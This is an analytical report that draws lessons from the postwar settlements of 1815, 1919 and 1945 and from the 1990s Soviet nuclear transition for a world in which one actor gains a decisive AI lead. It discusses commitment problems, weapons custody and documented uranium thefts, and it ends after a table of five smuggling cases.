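# Postwar settlements, the post-Soviet transition of the 1990s, and lessons for the aftermath of a decisive AI lead

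## What a settlement has to solve after one side wins

A postwar settlement is the set of treaties, institutions, payments and informal understandings that define relations between winners and losers after a major contest, even one not fought as a war. The best-known modern settlements followed the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 and the two world wars in 1919 and 1945. The most recent followed the Cold War, the forty-year rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. It ended between 1989 and 1991, when Moscow lost control of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union then broke up into fifteen countries. The United States had no rival left, and the government that had built one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals no longer existed.

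Similar questions now arise about artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some forecasters expect the first state or company to build it to pull far ahead of everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. This report calls it a decisive lead. Whoever held one would have won the contest, perhaps without a war, and would then have to decide how to use the resulting power.

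### The winner's surplus

In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) argues that a state that wins a great war gains far more power relative to others than it had before, just as the old rules have collapsed. It can dominate weaker states by using its advantage in every dispute over who gets what, withdraw, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that weaker states accept and that outlasts the advantage.

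Building an order is hard because weaker states have good reason to fear both domination and abandonment by the strongest state. A small country that ties its trade and defence to a much stronger one has little protection if the stronger state exploits it, and little protection against its old enemies if the stronger state loses interest. Ikenberry finds it puzzling that weak states ever agree to such an order. If they expect the stronger state's power to fade, they might do better to wait and bargain later.

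Ikenberry's answer is a trade. The winner practises strategic restraint, limiting its own use of power so that weaker states will accept the order it builds. It does this mainly through institutions, such as alliances and trade bodies, whose rules apply to the winner too. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to arrangements that suit the winner. The winner spends less on enforcement and keeps benefiting after its lead has shrunk. The others get a more predictable leading state, some say in its decisions, and help when they need it most. In an interview with the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid in about 2020, Ikenberry compared the winner's position to that of an ageing person, who does better to save for retirement than to gamble the money away in Las Vegas.

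The trade attracts losers because it limits the returns to power, meaning how much more an actor can take from others because it is ahead. Elections are the clearest example. A party that loses one in a working constitutional state gives up office but keeps its freedom and its chance of winning next time, so it can accept the result. Ikenberry argues that institutions can also limit the returns to power between states, though only partly. His model is an ideal type, and he finds only traces of it in the 1815 settlement and the fullest version among the industrial democracies after 1945.

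How far a winner can commit itself to restraint depends on the size of the power gap and the type of state. Counterintuitively, a wider gap helps. A very strong winner has more to offer and can more easily give up gains today for gains later, while very weak partners have more to fear and so value the protection more. Democracies argue in public, give foreigners ways to lobby them, and find it hard to reverse course overnight, all of which makes their promises easier to believe. The theory has little to offer those who face a winner bent on plunder, because Ikenberry writes about modern, "non-predator" states, as the historian Alex Roland (2003) pointed out in a review.

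The Cold War ended without a peace conference or a general treaty, although a 1990 treaty dealt with Germany. Ikenberry nevertheless likens its end to 1815, 1919 and 1945, and the comparison is fair on the points that matter to his theory: power shifted suddenly, one side's order collapsed, and the winner had to decide what to do next. In a later exchange with Walter Russell Mead, he used the phrase "post–Cold War settlement" for what Mead thought China, Iran and Russia wanted to undo. One large difference from the earlier cases was that the Western half of the old order still worked well in 1989, whereas in 1945 the old order had collapsed nearly everywhere. Much of the winner's choice was therefore whether to extend institutions it already had.

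Ikenberry goes further and credits those institutions with part of the Cold War's peaceful end. He argues that Soviet leaders gave way with little resistance, and accepted a united Germany inside NATO, the American-led military alliance, because the way the West organised itself made Western states less likely to take advantage of them. His claim is hard to test, because the Soviet government was so short of money in 1990 that it might have given way anyway.

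In *Pushing Restraint*, the historian J. M. Roberts (2001) objected that "settlement" is a simple word for a complicated thing. The peacemaking of 1919 and 1920 produced not only the treaty of Versailles but also those of St Germain, Neuilly, Trianon and Sèvres, and *After Victory* discusses none of the latter four. He had a similar complaint about "power", since the United States demobilised so fast after the First World War that it had lost much of its windfall of power almost before discussion of the treaties began. Both cautions apply at least as strongly to 1991, when a good part of the bargain was an informal understanding that the two sides sometimes interpreted differently.

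### Whether institutions hold the strong

The most damaging objection to Ikenberry's theory came from Randall Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001). Schweller called Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central idea, that membership of bodies such as NATO or the World Trade Organization effectively limits the leading state. Institutions, he wrote, "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". An institution controlled by a strong state can bind weak states but not the state that controls it, while one that no strong state controls lacks the power to bind any strong state. On Schweller's account, trust in American intentions kept Western Europe and Japan from turning against the United States after the Cold War, and the institutions were a result of that trust.

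The dispute matters a good deal to the loser. If the winner's benign intentions are what reassure it, the reassurance lasts only as long as those intentions do, and a state that has disarmed is relying on every future government of the winner to share them.

The following year, the journal that had published the review printed *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters between Robert Jervis, Henry Nau and Schweller. Jervis conceded that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He thought their real influence came earlier, in shaping what those leaders want and what means they have. Germany has no nuclear weapons today, for example, largely because NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group had met many of West Germany's needs for security and status decades before. Nau argued that, by Ikenberry's own analysis, institutions follow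 from the power gap and the type of state.

Schweller was not persuaded. He pointed out that since the Cold War the United States had hurried to enlarge NATO and had sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two wars in the Balkans, and questioned whether this was the record of a "bound hegemon". He also proposed a way to test the argument. If Jervis is right about slow learning and habit, states should break institutional rules less and less often, even as the leading power declines. If they break them more often as it declines, the institutions mostly reflected its strength.

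In 2019 Ikenberry returned to the argument in an article, *Reflections on After Victory*, and in a new preface to the book, and he conceded a good deal. The Iraq war of 2003 had persuaded him that the United States could abandon the postwar rules whenever it wished, so he now distinguished a strong version of his theory from a weak one. In the strong version, institutions make a drastic break impossible or nearly so. In the weak version, the leading state can break the rules but loses legitimacy and cooperation when it does. He found the weak version more plausible, and read George W. Bush's second term as an attempt to back away from a unilateral policy that had proved damaging.

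Donald Trump's first presidency was a bigger problem for the theory. In the 2019 preface, Ikenberry admitted that the theory had left out domestic politics and been too optimistic about liberal democracies, and that the idea of institutions growing ever harder to leave now looked rather fanciful. But NATO had not fallen apart, and the dismay of America's allies showed that they had believed in a bargain. Ikenberry also dropped the view that rules lock states in as a national constitution might. He now suggested that institutions create a political process in which governments meet, influence one another, and build domestic constituencies with a stake in continuing it.

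About a year later he told Ny Tid that Trump's conduct did not undermine the theory, since both the United States and the world were suffering for it. He may well be right about the harm. But a weak state deciding whether to hand over its weapons wants to know whether cheating would harm the winner enough to deter it, and the weak version of the theory can't answer that until somebody estimates how large the harm would be.

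### Why a weakening side may refuse a good deal

Research on why states fight helps explain what a settlement has to solve. Because war is destructive, there should nearly always be some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such deals exist under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can keep rational governments from reaching them. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but one cannot be trusted to keep it once its power has grown, and no higher authority can enforce it.

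Fearon described three kinds of commitment problem, and Robert Powell (2006) argued that a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power underlies all of them. One is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still can. Another is surprise attack, where striking first brings an advantage. In the third, states struggle to agree over things that themselves confer bargaining power. Powell's examples of the third are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967.

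In a small example, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in each of four periods. If they go to war, each side loses a one-time 0.1, and the winner owns the disputed thing for all remaining periods. A wins with probability 0.5 if they fight in the first period. From the second period on, A is stronger and wins with probability 0.9.

If B fights now, it expects half of 4, less the cost of the war:

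4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9

If B waits, the best it can get in the first period is the whole stake, worth 1. From then on A can threaten a war that would leave B with only

3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2

so A need offer no more than 0.2 for the three remaining periods together. Waiting is therefore worth 1.2 to B, and B fights. Kinder assumptions about the later bargaining do not rescue the peace. A's own expectation from a later war is 3 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 2.6, so even if B kept everything that the two sides saved by not fighting, it would have 0.4 for those periods and 1.4 in all.

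Yet the war wastes value that the two sides could share. Each side expects 1.9 from fighting now, and the whole stake is worth 4, so any binding deal that gave B between 1.9 and 2.1 would suit both. An even split in every period, for example, would be worth 2 to each. But from the second period on, the even split would give A only 1.5, while threatening war would get it 2.8. B therefore has no reason to rely on A's promise to keep to the split, even if A is sincere when making it.

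The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of how much restraint a settlement needs, which is less than an equal split. Suppose A lets B have the whole stake in the first period. B will then keep the peace if it can count on 0.3 in each later period, which brings its total to 1.9. A would have 2.1 over those three periods, against the 2.8 it could extort, so any penalty above 0.7 for breaking the deal would be enough to make A keep it. The weak version of Ikenberry's theory may help here, because the prospect of losing legitimacy and cooperation can restrain the winner as a binding rule would, provided that it would lose more that way than it would gain by cheating. As the power gap widens, the gains from cheating grow and those losses become too small to deter it. Ikenberry expects a wide gap to make both sides keener on a bargain, and he may be right, but it also makes the bargain less credible.

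"War" in the example stands for any damaging step that B can take only before the shift. Refusing to give up a weapon is another such step, and it closely resembles Powell's third case because the weapon is part of what would later enforce the deal. A winner whose lead will fade faces the same problem, since it has to judge whether the loser will keep its promises after recovering. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for AI that far surpasses human ability, and argues that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state builds such AI.

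### Four tasks after 1991

The United States and its allies faced four tasks, though persuading the Soviet Union not to fight a last war was not one of them. The theories cover some of these tasks better than others.

The most urgent problem was custody of dangerous weapons. Ikenberry, Fearon and Powell all write about states that control their own forces, but in 1991 the losing state disappeared. Somebody had to guard its warheads, uranium and plutonium, pay the guards, and decide which of the new countries would keep what.

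The second task was to make promises credible, and the commitment problem applies almost directly. The winners wanted disarmament and withdrawal at once, but most of what they could offer in exchange was good conduct later, when the other side would have less to bargain with.

Economic recovery was another problem. Ikenberry told Ny Tid that a victor has an incentive to invest in the state it has beaten, because the resulting ties consolidate its leading role and give weaker states a reason to join it. But Western governments still had to find the money for a country they had not defeated in battle and did not occupy.

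The last task was to find a place for the loser. Charles Glaser (2019) argues that the concept of a liberal international order focuses on relations among its members and neglects their relations with states outside it. Ikenberry's best evidence does come from members, especially West Germany and Japan. Russia in the 1990s clearly met his condition of a large power gap, but it was doubtful whether it met his condition of democracy, because nobody could say how long its new democracy would last. Russia was outside NATO and the European Community, and Western governments had to decide whether to let it in, on what terms, and what to offer it if they did not.

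## 1815 to 1945: what earlier settlements left open

The winners of 1815, 1919 and 1945 also had to deal with dangerous arms, make promises others would believe, restart economies and decide where the loser belonged. They did some of this well and put off the rest, which led to much of the later trouble.

### Vienna and the return of France

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia had to make peace with France twice. Their terms in the first Treaty of Paris, in May 1814, were lenient. They left France its borders of 1792, demanded no indemnity, and dealt with a restored Bourbon king, Louis XVIII. They sent Napoleon to rule the island of Elba with a small guard and a promised French pension of two million francs a year. Because Louis's government never paid the pension and nobody watched the island closely, the allies had to fight Napoleon again. He sailed for France in February 1815 with about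 a thousand men, and the campaign that followed ended at Waterloo in June.

The second Treaty of Paris, that November, was harsher. France shrank to roughly its borders of 1790, owed an indemnity of 700 million francs, and had to pay for an allied occupation army of 150,000 men for up to five years. But it kept its own army, and the allies relied on stronger neighbours to contain it. They had already joined Belgium to the Dutch kingdom and extended Prussia to the Rhine, and they spent part of the indemnity on border fortresses. They also renewed their alliance against France and agreed to meet regularly.

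France could bear the terms because they soon ended. It borrowed from the banks Baring and Hope to settle the indemnity. At the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, the allies agreed to withdraw their troops two years early and admitted France to their meetings. As a precaution, they also secretly renewed their four-power alliance against France.

France also regained its standing partly because the winners needed it against one another. In January 1815, during the Congress of Vienna, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with the French envoy, Talleyrand, against their allies Russia and Prussia in a dispute over Poland and Saxony. Russia had much less such leverage in 1991, when there was one dominant winner.

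The peacemakers of 1815 left the Ottoman Empire out of the settlement and offered little to people who wanted constitutions or nations of their own. Belgium broke away from the Dutch in 1830, revolutions spread across Europe in 1848, and a dispute over Ottoman affairs drew Britain and France into the Crimean War against Russia in 1854. But by then the great powers had gone nearly forty years without fighting one another. Paul Schroeder's *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994) attributes this long peace to governments that had learned to accept common rules. Exhaustion after two decades of war and fear of revolution at home probably explain some of it too.

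### Versailles and its missing enforcers

In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and an air force, and demilitarised the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927, and Allied troops stayed in the Rhineland until 1930. The German army still evaded the limits, secretly training pilots and tank crews during the 1920s in Soviet Russia, which the settlement had also isolated.

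The promises to France failed sooner than the limits on German arms. France had given up its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany in return for British and American treaties of guarantee. A guarantee obliges the giver to act if someone attacks the state it protects, whereas an assurance only states an intention to respect that state's security. The US Senate never voted on the American guarantee, and the British one lapsed because it depended on American ratification. The Senate also rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so the United States stayed out of the League of Nations, the new body meant to uphold the peace.

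Under the Treaty of Versailles, German disarmament was meant to make possible a general limitation of arms by all nations. German governments read this as obliging the victors to limit their arms too, but the victors mostly treated it as a hope. Hitler used the dispute to justify withdrawing Germany from the League of Nations and the world disarmament conference in October 1933.

The most famous attack on the treaty's economic terms came from John Maynard Keynes, who represented the British Treasury at the peace conference, resigned in June 1919, and published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* that December. He argued that the treaty damaged everything the German economy had depended on, namely its overseas trade, its coal and iron, and its transport and customs system, and then demanded sums that only a thriving exporter could earn. Keynes estimated that Germany could pay no more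 than £2 billion. He proposed to fix the bill at that figure, credit Germany with £500 million for ships and other property it had surrendered, and collect the rest in thirty yearly payments of £50 million. He also proposed that the allies cancel their debts to one another and organise a loan to revive trade.

The treaty set no total for reparations. In 1921 the allies set one of 132 billion gold marks, about £6.5 billion, but 82 billion of that was in bonds that hardly anyone expected Germany to redeem. The remaining 50 billion marks came to about £2.5 billion, not far above Keynes's ceiling. Germany had paid roughly 20 billion marks by the time its creditors gave up collecting in 1932.

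Later writers have argued that the treaty was workable and that the winners failed to enforce it. The French economist Étienne Mantoux, in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946), pointed out that Hitler's yearly spending on rearmament was several times the annual payment Keynes had thought impossible. Sally Marks, in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978), argued that Germany lacked the will to pay more than it lacked the means. Stephen Schuker, in *American "Reparations" to Germany* (1988), calculated that the foreign loans Germans failed to repay exceeded the total their country paid in reparations.

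Mantoux's comparison shows less than it seems to, because a government that builds tanks can pay its own workers in its own currency, while one that pays reparations also has to earn foreign money by exporting more than it imports, and the creditor countries were not eager to take German goods. Still, the critics are right that the treaty didn't fail only because of its own terms. In January 1923, after Germany fell behind on deliveries of coal and timber, France and Belgium tried to enforce the treaty by occupying the industrial Ruhr. Britain disapproved, the German government paid its workers to resist, and the mark, already falling fast, became worthless. France was reluctant to try again alone. When German troops marched into the Rhineland in March 1936, Britain and France protested but took no action.

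The two explanations are complementary. Enforcement depended on voters in the winning countries believing the terms were just, and Keynes had persuaded many of them, especially in Britain, that the terms were unjust.

Germany also entered the new order late and only partly. It joined the League in 1926, after the Locarno treaties of 1925 had guaranteed its western borders. Its borders with Poland and Czechoslovakia had no such guarantee, and Hitler seized territory across them in 1938 and 1939.

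### 1945: a place for the losers, none for an ally

After the Second World War the winners occupied Germany and Japan and dissolved their armed forces, so disarmament no longer depended on the loser's cooperation. The harder decision was whether to rearm West Germany, once the United States wanted its soldiers against the Soviet Union. West Germany joined NATO in 1955, after renouncing the manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on its soil. By then its coal and steel, the raw materials of any rearmament, were under an authority it shared with France and four other countries.

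In 1945 Washington ordered its occupation authorities in Germany to take no steps towards the country's economic rehabilitation. It changed course in 1947, when the occupation was expensive and communist parties were strong in France and Italy. That June the secretary of state, George Marshall, offered American money for a recovery programme that the Europeans would plan together. Under the Marshall Plan the United States gave western European countries, including West Germany, about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, mostly as grants. An agreement in 1953 roughly halved Germany's foreign debts and postponed claims for wartime reparations until a final settlement.

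Historians disagree about how much Marshall Plan aid contributed to Europe's recovery. Alan Milward, in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), argued that the recovery was under way before the aid arrived. The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen, in *The Marshall Plan* (1991), agreed that the sums were too small to explain the boom through investment alone, but thought the conditions attached to them mattered more because they pushed governments towards open markets and stable budgets. People who called for a Marshall Plan for Russia in the 1990s were therefore invoking a programme whose money may have been less important than its conditions.

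The Soviet Union was one of the winners in 1945, but the allies never agreed on its place in the postwar settlement. At Potsdam they decided to treat Germany as a single economic unit, then quarrelled over what that meant. Moscow wanted $10 billion in reparations and was stripping factories from its zone, while the Americans and British were paying to feed theirs. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, walked out of the talks on Marshall's offer of aid in July 1947, and Moscow made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay away. A new currency in the western zones led to the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states. The four occupying powers did not sign a final treaty on Germany until 1990.

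The success in the west and the failure in the east reinforced each other. Fear of the Soviet Union made Americans willing to pay for their former enemies' recovery and to keep troops in Europe. By 1991 that fear was largely gone.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. President Truman asked Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, what to do with it. Allison writes in *The National Insecurity of AI* that Stimson recommended sharing it with the Soviet Union and Britain so that the three countries could supervise a global nuclear order.

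In a memorandum of September 1945, Stimson proposed a guarded offer to Moscow, to be made directly and with British support. The United States would stop work on bombs and lock away its existing ones if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. The three would exchange knowledge about peaceful uses of atomic energy. Stimson assumed that the Soviet Union would get the bomb in four to twenty years, and thought the date mattered much less than whether it would then be a willing partner. Truman's cabinet split over the proposal, and the president chose to work through the United Nations.

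In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous nuclear operation, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and leave harmless work to individual states. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed much of the thinking behind the plan. A national enrichment plant would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess at a state's motives, and other states would have some warning before the plant yielded a bomb.

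The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls worked. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered that states should first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, and discuss controls afterwards.

Moscow had serious reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. It would have had to open its territory and surrender control of its uranium while the Americans still had bombs, and trust them to disarm later. It would also have lost its veto over punishment by a body in which the United States could usually find a majority. Gromyko's plan posed the reverse problem for the Americans, who would have disarmed first and relied on an unverified Soviet promise. This was a nearly pure commitment problem, but a better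 sequence of steps might not have solved it. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that any American offer would have stopped it.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953.

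The American monopoly on the bomb was a real lead but never a decisive one. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, it had sent most of its army home, and Soviet troops stood in the middle of Europe. It could not dictate terms, and its bombs did not prevent the blockade of Berlin. It could use the monopoly as a bargaining chip, but one that lost value every year. As Allison points out, the American and Soviet governments did later find a common interest in keeping the bomb from other states and built the non-proliferation regime on it, but the monopoly had ended long before then.

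### How long peace lasts

Three settlements are too few to establish a pattern, and political scientists have looked for one in larger sets of wars. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna examined about fifty ceasefires in wars between states after 1945. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that fighting will resume at each point in time if it hasn't already. A ceasefire that still holds when the data end counts as having lasted at least until then.

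States that would have stayed at peace anyway may find it easier to sign elaborate agreements, so the agreements themselves may not be what keeps the peace. Fortna therefore controlled for other influences on the prospects for peace, including how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong the two sides were. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace. The measures that made a difference included demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers, and joint commissions to settle disputes. Versailles had a demilitarised zone, but its main third-party guarantee never came into force.

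Enforcement may matter less than whether both sides accept the terms. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argued that monitors and penalties will often fail if one side expects a new war to bring it a better deal. They found that ceasefires made under outside pressure were significantly more likely to break down. Ceasefires lasted longer when one side had consistently won the battles, presumably because both sides could see who had won the war. The First World War fits this pattern. German armies were advancing in France as late as July 1918 and still stood on foreign soil at the armistice, and many Germans never accepted that they had lost. The Cold War ended without a battlefield result to show the two sides who had won.

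*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) posed a more direct challenge. It expanded Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the victor imposed a new regime on the loser. This benefit faded over time if the regime was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy.

Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945 are the natural examples, and E-IR's *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* uses all three. But the result is hard to interpret, because these countries also had American troops, American aid and a shared enemy, and a statistical model can't easily separate the effects of those from the effect of a new constitution. Imposing a new regime on Russia was not an option in 1991, because Russians had changed their own regime and nobody was going to occupy a country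 with thousands of nuclear warheads.

Simple counts seem to favour diplomacy. Using figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, the newsletter Abroad Review counts 72 endings of conflicts between states from 1946 to 2023. Fighting resumed within ten years after 5 of the 33 ceasefires or peace agreements (15%) and 13 of the 39 military endings (33%). When fighting resumed, the pause had lasted an average of 6.4 years after diplomacy and 3.1 years after a military ending.

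An earlier comparison by the Uppsala researcher Joakim Kreutz allows a partial check. The web appendix to his article *How and When Armed Conflicts End* (2010) lists 61 interstate episodes between 1946 and 2001, which makes a total of 72 by 2023 plausible. He could match 54 of them with a second dataset, and half of those 54 had ended in a peace agreement or ceasefire, close to Abroad Review's 46%. His comparison does not cover whether fighting resumed, so the 15% and 33% rest on Abroad Review's count alone.

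With so few cases, a gap this wide between the two percentages would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if the type of ending made no difference. The true rates may also be somewhat higher, because conflicts that ended after 2013 had not had ten years to resume by 2023.

The bigger difficulty is that "military" includes conflicts in which fighting merely died down, which in the Uppsala data can mean only that battle deaths fell below 25 in a calendar year. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021) reserves "victory" for cases where one side comprehensively defeats or eliminates the other, or the other capitulates. Eritrea and Ethiopia, for example, fought a major battle in 2016 and recorded no deaths in 2017, so their conflict counts as ended by low activity, although neither side had won.

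Of Kreutz's 54 matched episodes, 27 ended without an agreement or ceasefire, and only 11 of those 27 were victories. If the same proportion held for Abroad Review's 39 military endings, about 16 were victories, and in the other 23 the fighting died down without one. The 13 conflicts that resumed may all have followed victories, or may all have been among the other 23, so the rate of renewed fighting after an outright victory could be anywhere from zero to about 80%.

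## 1991 to 1996: nuclear weapons and material in a collapsing state

In the autumn of 1991, Western governments feared that the Soviet army would soon be too weak to guard its own weapons, whereas the winners of earlier wars had feared the loser's military strength.

Nobody outside Moscow knew how many nuclear weapons there were. In January 1992, Norris's survey *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* gave the usual estimate of 27,000 operational warheads, and Norris thought retired ones might bring the total to 30,000 or more. About 12,000 of the operational warheads were strategic (long-range) and 15,000 were tactical (for battlefields, ships and air defence). Russia had 77% of them, Ukraine 15%, Kazakhstan 5% and Belarus 3%.

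Later estimates of the number of warheads still differed. In *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, De Andreis and Calogero (1995) used CIA and Russian data to put the total at 32,000 in mid-1993. In September 1994, the Pentagon estimated that Russia had about 25,000. Russia was reportedly dismantling some 1,500 warheads a year, and about 2,300 were still in other republics. Together, these account for a little over 4,000 of the difference. The other 3,000 or so reflect uncertain counting and are not evidence that any warheads had gone missing.

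Fissile material was even harder to count. This is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, and it is the hardest part to make. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. A Soviet official said in November 1991 that his country had made "well over" 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and Norris put the plutonium made for weapons at about 120 tonnes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, estimated in 2011 that the true figure for uranium was about 1,250 tonnes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Even the lower totals, which include material already in warheads, would have been enough for more than 30,000 bombs.

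The popular phrase "loose nukes" lumped together three different dangers. It could be unclear who commanded a warhead's guards, even if the guards were loyal and the locks were strong. Uranium in a laboratory could be almost unguarded. And people who knew how to make a bomb could sell their knowledge abroad if their pay stopped. Norris reported a CIA estimate that about 900,000 people had clearance to work with nuclear weapons in some way, but only 2,000 knew weapon design in detail, and another 3,000 to 5,000 had worked on enriching uranium or producing plutonium.

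### Who could launch the missiles

On 18 August 1991, a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, tried to seize power while President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday in the Crimea. About a hundred metres from his house, three officers kept watch over the Cheget, a briefcase with equipment he could use to authorise a nuclear strike. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translated testimony that these officers and their superiors gave to Russian prosecutors. At 4:32 that afternoon, the officers lost all their lines, which the KGB ran, except a radio telephone to the local exchange, and the exchange soon stopped answering. The next day the General Staff flew the officers back to Moscow with the briefcase, its memory erased.

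The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had the other two briefcases. Tsypkin counts both men as supporters of the coup. It is unclear whether they could have launched missiles without Gorbachev. The colonel in charge of the president's link testified that the whole command system was disabled without it. The head of the Soviet military-industrial commission said the General Staff could still have retaliated against an attack.

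Part of the explanation may be that the briefcases could only authorise a launch. Western specialists cited in The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* said that missile crews also needed enabling codes to unlock the weapons, and that the military controlled those codes. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes himself and shut the politicians out. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any launch order from the plotters.

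Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers worked and that the weakness was political, since the KGB cut off the commander-in-chief and the General Staff tolerated it. That seems right, though nearly all the evidence comes from men explaining their conduct after the coup had failed. Official reassurances at the time were unreliable. On 21 August the Soviet foreign minister said that the command structure had not changed "in any way" (Los Angeles Times, *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*, 1991). Senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September, asked him about nuclear control and came away unconvinced, according to the National Security Archive (2021), which published a record of their talk.

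### The tactical withdrawals

Tactical warheads were a more likely target for thieves than strategic ones. They were easier to move, some were old, and the army had apparently kept them in all fifteen Soviet republics. The army had probably removed those in Armenia and Azerbaijan before the coup because of ethnic fighting there, and apparently removed those in the Baltic states soon after it.

On 27 September 1991, President George Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked Gorbachev to respond. On 5 October, Gorbachev matched every step and also promised to move the warheads of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles to central bases. De Andreis and Calogero calculate that the two announcements started the transfer of some 15,000 Soviet warheads to fewer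 and safer places.

The process moved quickly partly because there was no treaty. Negotiating definitions and inspections could have taken years, and the Soviet Union would have dissolved before it could sign. The commitment problem hardly arose, because the United States was giving up weapons it had little use for anymore and would have lost little if Moscow had not followed.

The republics agreed in December 1991 to send their remaining tactical warheads to Russia by 1 July 1992. The last shipment left Ukraine in early May, although the Ukrainian government had paused the transfers in March. Moving the warheads carried some risk, and Blair (1992) described the fear that renegades would steal or buy them while the army was packing up thousands. Norris was less worried, noting that the warheads travelled under heavy military guard in special vehicles that reportedly would not start without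 a secret code.

But no foreign inspector counted the warheads as they left or arrived. In September 1994, the US deputy defence secretary, John Deutch, could say only that Russia had between 6,000 and 13,000 non-strategic warheads. Russia also did much less to consolidate its weapons once they were on its soil, and still kept them at more than 100 sites, while the United States used about a dozen. When Russia went to war in Chechnya in December 1994, its army ran the campaign from Mozdok, a town that also had a base for nuclear bombers.

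### Why the guarding of uranium and plutonium failed

Warheads had serial numbers and their own guards. The Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate kept many of them in bunkers away from the troops who would fire them, so a thief would have needed accomplices in two organisations. But uranium and plutonium were also in research institutes, fuel factories and naval stores, often as powder or fuel rods that staff handled every day.

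The Soviet system had protected this material mainly by controlling people. Much of the work was in closed cities, which outsiders needed a permit to enter. The KGB watched the staff, who were well paid and proud of their jobs, and a thief had little chance of crossing the border or finding a foreign buyer. Plant managers therefore saw less need for fences, cameras and exact inventories. Ewell (1998) reported in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995* that at some sites physical protection had amounted to a rusty padlock on an old gate, and clerks had recorded the material in handwritten ledgers.

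The old controls weakened just as the incentive to steal grew. Scientific American's *The Real Threat of Nuclear Smuggling* (1996) blamed the collapse of the KGB and low wages that often arrived late. Some guards went unpaid for months and left their posts, and power cuts disabled alarms and cameras, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. A contributor to PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №1 1996* complained that the Defence Ministry had for years blocked the work of Gosatomnadzor, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, despite presidential orders.

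Uranium was the easier material to steal. Bukharin (1997), in *Securing Russia's HEU Stocks*, explained that fresh highly enriched uranium needs no sealed container, that staff often have long and legitimate access to it, and that its weak radiation is hard to detect.

### Five thefts

*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists ten incidents between 1992 and 1995 that involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The five below are the best documented. The last column compares the amount of uranium-235 or plutonium in each with the IAEA's figure for one bomb.

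| Case | Material | Uranium-235 or plutonium | Share of one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium | 1.35 kg | 5% |
| Andreyeva Guba, 1993 | 1.8 kg of 36% enriched uranium | 0.65 kg | 3% |
| Sevmorput, 1993 | 4.5 kg of 20% enriched uranium | 0.9 kg | 4% |
| Munich, 1994 | 560 g of mixed uranium and plutonium fuel | 0.36 kg | 5% |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.7 kg of 87.7% enriched uranium | 2.4 kg | 9% |

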